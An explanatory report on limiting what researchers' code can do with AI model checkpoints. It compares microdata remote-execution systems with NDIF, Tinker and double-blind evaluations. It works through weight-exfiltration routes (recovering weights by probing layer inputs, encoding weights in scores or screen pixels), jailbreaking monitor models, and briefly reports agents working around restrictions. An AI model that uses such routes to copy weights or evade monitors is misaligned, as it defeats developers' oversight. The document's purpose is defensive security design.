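| What the user can write | Commands in a special language | ehrQL for the data, then R, Python or Stata | Any program that the agency's software can run |
| Records the user sees | None | Random dummy patients | Artificial records with realistic patterns |
| What people check | Contracts with institutions, suspicious behaviour | Each project, and every result that leaves | Every final result |
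| Accuracy of the results | Slightly altered, much less reliable for small groups | Exact, apart from changes made for the output check | Exact, apart from changes made for the output check |

Systems that let users run a wider range of analyses leave more work for the checkers. Statistics Norway can return results without a human check because it has decided in advance how to alter the output of every command it allows. When researchers want a new method, however, somebody has to add the command and work out how to protect its output, as Statistics Canada found with RTRA. OpenSAFELY's researchers can load a new R package the same day if the data centre has it, but two people then have to understand the output.

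Neither microdata.no nor OpenSAFELY appears to have had a publicly known breach, though, as with LISSY, a leak through an ordinary-looking result might go unnoticed. According to *Confidentiality and linked data*, the researchers who misused RADL wanted more control over the data, not to identify anyone. Researchers who find microdata.no's language too narrow may be tempted to misuse it for the same reason, though they can apply for the files instead.

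The approaches also differ in how quickly an ordinary mistake comes to light. Suppose a few people in the real file have an impossible age of 999. A microdata.no user who tabulates age may see the value within seconds and can exclude it with one more command. OpenSAFELY's random dummy patients won't include it unless somebody added it, so a researcher first notices a strange average in Airlock, then corrects the code and runs the job again. With a validation service, the researcher finds out only when the final results come back, unless the model that made the artificial records copied the error.

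## Limiting what code may do with AI model checkpoints

A microdata centre has failed if it leaks even one household's record out of a million. A model checkpoint is one very large file, and a thief who gets a thousandth of it has almost nothing usable. This gives AI developers an advantage over statistical offices when running other people's code, but their users also need more freedom than most LISSY users.

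### Who needs the weights

Most people who use an AI model send text and get text back, which requires no access to the weights. Researchers who study a model's internals, in what is called interpretability research, need more access than that. A model processes text in layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another, and researchers call these intermediate numbers activations. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) says that interpretability researchers usually insert experimental code between the steps of a model's computation.

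| Who | What they do with the model |
|---|---|
| Interpretability researchers | Read and change activations, compute gradients (how strongly each number affects the output), sometimes edit weights |
| Evaluators | Collect responses, check the probabilities of individual words, sometimes read or change activations |
| Fine-tuning teams | Run the model on examples, compute gradients, adjust weights, sample responses |
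| AI agents doing research | Any of these, in much larger numbers |

*The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*, a 2025 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives an informed guess that 90% of researchers doing fine-tuning at leading AI developers run their scripts on machines with access to the weights. Such a script can save a copy of the weights to disk.

Many of these researchers could do their work with less access. Engineers who make models run faster can usually work on an early checkpoint that isn't very capable, and research on the first stage of training mostly uses small models. Redwood Research names interpretability as the main work that needs detailed access to the weights of the strongest models.

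### What corresponds to printing a record

Most of the dangerous steps in a microdata job have a counterpart in a checkpoint job.

| Microdata job | Checkpoint job |
|---|---|
| Printing a record | Printing some of the weights |
| Writing records to a file | Saving a copy of the checkpoint to disk |
| Calling the operating system | Opening a network connection, or looking through the server's files |
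| Returning a long listing | Returning large tables of weights or activations |
| Debugging on a test file | Debugging on a small model, an early checkpoint or a skeleton without weights |
| Asking for the mean income of one household | Getting the model to reproduce a secret |

A filter on command names would have the same weakness here as in LISSY. A made-up example is a layer with two inputs, two outputs and four weights.

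| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Output 2 | 2 | 5 |

Suppose a filter blocks any command that prints weights, but lets users set a layer's inputs and read its outputs. In a layer with two inputs and two outputs, the first output might be three times input 1 plus input 2, and the second twice input 1 plus five times input 2. A user who sets the inputs to 1 and 0 gets 3 and 2, and setting them to 0 and 1 gives 1 and 5. Those four numbers are the layer's weights, which the user has recovered without a command that prints them. The developer can't forbid setting inputs and reading outputs without stopping most interpretability research.

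But this trick doesn't reduce the amount of output the thief needs. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 100 million weights, and the thief would need 10,000 replies of 10,000 numbers each, which is also 100 million numbers. A thief can compress the weights, but can't get them all out in a few lines, the way a microdata user could with one person's income. The developer can therefore guard against theft by limiting the amount of output, without needing to recognise every trick.

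### NDIF runs experiments on open models

The closest existing relative of LISSY is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research service that runs experiments on large models. Researchers write these experiments with NNsight, a software package for Python. As Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe the 2024 design, a job goes through these steps:

1. The researcher downloads a skeleton of the model, which has the layers and their dimensions but no weights.
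2. The researcher writes the experiment in a marked block of Python. One example sets three numbers inside Llama 3.1 8B to 10 while the model processes "The truth is the". The model then predicts a word like "lie" instead of "truth".
3. NNsight can check on the researcher's own computer that the tables of numbers have matching dimensions, which catches many bugs before submission.
4. NNsight converts the block into a graph, a list of operations and the connections between them, and sends it to NDIF.
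5. NDIF runs these operations alongside the model's own and returns only the values that the researcher marked with `.save()`.

NNsight sends the server a graph of the operations to run, so the server could refuse any graph that contains an operation not on an allowlist. This would make an allowlist much easier to enforce than in SAS, where macros can hide a forbidden command.

Anyone with the model provider's permission can download the models NDIF hosts, so NDIF doesn't use the design to keep weights secret. NNsight supports all 217 basic operations of PyTorch, the most common software for building such models, as well as weight updates and training loops. Users work on a copy of the weights, so one user's changes don't affect another's experiment. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could feasibly adopt the system for secret models. Companies would at least have to stop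 users from saving weights, limit the size of results, and accept that the skeleton reveals the model's architecture.

According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the service is free for academic users with a US affiliation or collaborator, and a job may take only a fraction of a second. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* reports over 100 universities and labs. It lets users request checkpoints as well as finished models, and the largest model it lists has 405 billion weights.

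Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built an internal system called Garçon that let its researchers run arbitrary code on a hosted model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that this makes it unsafe for several users to share one running model, so each user needs a separate copy. Allowing arbitrary Python code therefore takes more computing power, and such code is also harder to check.

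### Tinker offers a handful of operations

Tinker, a fine-tuning service that the company Thinking Machines launched in October 2025, is closer to RTRA's short list of procedures. Users write their training program on their own computers and call a few operations on the company's servers:

- `forward_backward` runs the model on examples and computes the gradients.
- `optim_step` uses the gradients to adjust the model.
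- `sample` returns responses.

Users can also download what they have trained. Tinker trains a LoRA, a small set of extra numbers that modifies what each layer does, and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. For the layer with 100 million weights, a LoRA might consist of two narrow tables, 10,000 by 16 and 16 by 10,000, which together hold 320,000 numbers, or 0.32% of the layer. The download is of little use to anyone who doesn't have the original model.

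These few operations are enough for most common training methods. Thinking Machines named groups at Princeton, Stanford, Berkeley and Redwood Research as early users in its launch statement, with projects ranging from theorem proving to chemistry. Like NDIF, Tinker hosts models whose weights anybody can already download, so nobody has yet had much reason to steal them through it.

Redwood Research wants AI companies to build services like Tinker for their own staff. Redwood had early access to Tinker in exchange for bug reports and the use of Redwood's name. It expects researchers to accept such an interface because it is more flexible than earlier ones, which only let them supply data for a fixed training method. Network calls might slow training, but the server can also combine requests from several users, and it is unclear which effect is larger.

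### OpenMined brings secret models and secret tests together

Evaluators of AI models often have secrets too. If a developer sees their test questions, the questions may end up in the training data and inflate later models' scores. The nonprofit OpenMined develops PySyft, software for running code on data or models that belong to somebody else. A researcher proposes questions remotely and the model's owner approves them, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025). The basic procedure is similar to the Hungarian statistical office's.

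In 2024 OpenMined tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, using only public material, namely the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology data set. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first such evaluations in which both the model and the questions were secret (Isaac, Messing and Lum 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI, a nonprofit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it with its own.

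*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes running an evaluation in a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt its memory so that even the cloud company can't read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software, which lets both sides check what is running before they upload anything. Each side then submits its files and code, and nothing runs until both have approved it. Either side may hide part of its code if software confirms that the hidden part calls only methods from an allowlist, none of which can send data out.

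The pilot didn't fully meet this standard. Google's model depended on proprietary code, and rewriting it with open methods would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect everything. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running, so the evaluators had to trust Google more than they would under the intended design.

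The secrecy also kept Google, the developer, from making the output check that every data centre relies on. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's responses, and according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses. Google had to trust its review of the evaluator's code, though it could still have limited the size of the results, because that doesn't require reading them.

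Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck is legal agreements and human code review, while the enclave slows computation by less than 5%. That bottleneck is manageable for two evaluations, just as Statistics Canada could read every program when it received fewer than a hundred a month.

| | NDIF | Tinker | Gemini pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted operations | Nearly anything PyTorch can do | Gradients, training steps, sampling, downloading a LoRA | Code that both sides have approved |
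| What comes back | Values the user marks | Responses, training results, the LoRA | Results, to one side or both |
| Limit on output size | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Are the weights secret? | No | No | Yes |
| Reported use | Over 100 universities and labs | Four named groups at launch | Two evaluations |

### How much a limit on output protects

A household record fits in a few hundred bytes. At 300 bytes per record, a 100-kilobyte listing can hold 333 records, and the income of household 5 takes up only five characters. Any limit on listing size that leaves room for a regression table would also leave room for that income.

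A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. The number of 100-kilobyte listings needed to hold it is

1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 100,000 bytes = 10,000,000.

If LISSY's 36,280 jobs a year had each returned 100 kilobytes of the model's weights and nothing else, users would have needed 276 years to extract them all. The next table compares the model with the 1995 family survey on ANDRE, which had about 142 million characters.

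| Output per job | Jobs to copy the survey | Jobs to copy the model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 scores of three digits (125 bytes) | 1.1 million | 8 billion |
| 100 kilobytes | 1,420 | 10 million |
| 1.5 megabytes, ANDRE's early limit | 95 | 667,000 |
| 8 megabytes, JoSuA's limit | 18 | 125,000 |

These numbers understate the difference in protection, because one leaked record is enough to harm a respondent, while a thief needs nearly all of a model's weights.

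The first row assumes that the system returns only scores in a fixed format. A three-digit score has 1,000 possible values, so it can carry about 10 bits, and a hundred scores can carry about 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. A dishonest user could still encode weights in the scores, but would need 8 billion jobs. Rounding works well here because it reduces the amount of data each score can carry, although it often fails to hide a household's income.

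A limit on each job isn't enough if jobs are fast. A user who submitted two jobs a second, each returning 100 kilobytes, would have the whole terabyte in 58 days, and several users could share the work. The limit should apply to the total output of all users over a long period. An allowance of 10 gigabytes a year would permit 100,000 full listings, nearly three times LISSY's yearly number of jobs, and copying the model at that rate would take a century.

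Anthropic already uses the size of its models to protect them, though its aim is to prevent theft in general rather than to give researchers access. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the company's model weights. Anthropic calls these limits preliminary and doesn't publish the rate, which determines how long it would take to copy the weights out.

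| Outbound rate | Time to copy a terabyte |
|---|---|
| 100 megabytes a second | 2.8 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 12 days |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 3.2 years |

Anthropic hopes eventually to lower outbound data transfer rates so far that it would probably detect a theft of the weights before it was complete. Employees who need the weights must also get time-limited approval from a second person. However, the standard that these measures implement doesn't cover insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. Researchers who run their own code on a checkpoint would often be in that position.

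Size protects small models much less. A model with a billion weights fits in 10,000 listings of 100 kilobytes, and LISSY's users would have submitted that many jobs in about 100 days. A thief can also store the weights less precisely. At half a byte each, the trillion-weight model shrinks to 500 gigabytes, probably with some loss of quality.

Checkpoints from the same training run may be similar, so a thief who has one might need only the differences to reconstruct the next, and these could compress well. If a developer has fine-tuned a public trillion-weight model with a LoRA like the one above, the secret part is only about 3.2 gigabytes.

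### What fits in a short result

Some secrets about a model, such as the number and width of its layers, take up a few dozen bytes and are as small a piece of data as a household's income. Redwood Research is unsure how much it matters if competitors learn a model's architecture, because its impression is that architectural changes account for a minority of the improvement in training methods since the transformer, the 2017 design behind most language models.

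The model's responses are more worrying. A checkpoint saved before safety training may answer questions that the finished model refuses, and instructions for making a weapon could fit on a page. A model may also have memorised private text from its training data. No practical limit on output size will stop these leaks, so a person or a program has to check the content, as in a microdata centre.

Users may also use their access to learn how to misuse the model elsewhere. Companies use some models to monitor others. Redwood Research warns that a person with unmonitored access could try jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) until one works on the monitor. That prompt may be a few sentences long. With a service like Tinker, the developer can log every response, but it is unclear whether the developer could detect someone secretly training a model to behave badly.

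Finally, a competitor can train another model to imitate the responses. This requires many responses but not the weights, and ordinary paying customers can attempt it too, so limits on research jobs do little to prevent it.

### Research that needs long outputs

A long listing is a useful warning sign in LISSY, but not in interpretability research, where ordinary work can produce a lot of data. Suppose a model has 100 layers and produces 10,000 activations per layer for each token (a word or part of a word), stored at two bytes each. That is 2 megabytes per token, or 2 gigabytes for a document of 1,000 tokens. Saving all the activations for 500 documents would take up a terabyte, as much as the model's weights.

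Researchers can avoid most of this by doing the calculations on the server. In activation patching, for example, they copy activations from one run of the model into another and measure how much the answer changes. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that NDIF, which calculates this change on the server and returns only the result, was much faster than Petals, an older system that sends the activations to the researcher's computer and back. Researchers would therefore have a reason to keep their outputs small even without a limit.

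Some projects still need the activations themselves, for instance to train another model on them. The developer could store them next to the checkpoint and let later jobs use them, as JoSuA lets a publication job open data saved during previews.

### Debugging without seeing everything

Debugging is much easier to allow on checkpoints than on microdata. Seeing a single record can be a disclosure, but a researcher can see thousands of weights or activations without learning anything worth stealing. The developer could therefore let researchers print values and work interactively, as long as the total amount of data they see stays small.

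For example, an experiment might fail because the numbers in layer 60 have become too large for the computer to represent. The researcher could print ten values from each layer to find where the problem starts. For a model with 100 layers, at 10 characters a value, the output would be 10 kilobytes, a tenth of one listing.

This weakens the objection that job submission frustrates researchers, but doesn't remove it, because they are still limited to the operations the developer has allowed. The developer can avoid this by allowing general Python, but a Python program, like a SAS macro, can assemble the names of functions as it runs and then call them, and a blocklist won't catch those calls. The developer then has to isolate the program from the network and other users' files, and rely on the limit on output.

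### When AI agents submit the jobs

If 100 agents each submitted a job every five minutes, day and night, they would submit 28,800 jobs a day and reach LISSY's yearly total in about 30 hours. IAB's staff needed 16 minutes for an average check. At that rate, checking one day's jobs would take 7,680 hours, or an eight-hour day for each of 960 people.

IAB's solution is to check only results meant for publication. This can't be used unchanged with an agent, because an agent that reads a preview has a copy of it, which it can write into a file or a message. The agent would have to run inside the secure system, so that staff could leave its intermediate results unchecked and review only the final report.

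Agents have sometimes worked around restrictions that kept them from finishing a task, so developers can't assume that agents will follow a written rule. Redwood Research recommends services like Tinker for both agents and people, because weights are much harder to copy without direct access to them.

### The case for vetted interactive access

A developer could instead follow the statistical offices and give a small number of approved researchers a remote desktop, with general Python and full access to the checkpoint. This would suit interpretability research, because researchers often don't know in advance which operations they will need, and a new method may require one that isn't on the permitted list. Restrictions can also backfire, as they may have done with RADL.

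Vetted access is also easier to supervise if few people need it. Redwood Research argues that moving most researchers to a restricted service would be a big improvement even if 10% kept direct access, because the developer could focus on that group. Developers already give some evaluators direct access to frontier weights, and Trask and colleagues report that these evaluators tend to have close relationships with the developer, for example as employees.

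Statistical offices mostly deal with curious or careless academics, but model weights may attract state-backed thieves, who could bribe a researcher or take over an account.

A remote desktop also sends out a lot of data. A full high-definition image has about 2 million pixels at 3 bytes each, or 6.2 megabytes, and a program could encode weights in the colours. Someone who captured one such image every second without errors would have a terabyte in about 45 hours. Photographs of the screen or compressed video would capture much less, but a developer who offers a remote desktop should still limit how much data it can send and count that data towards the same total as the files.
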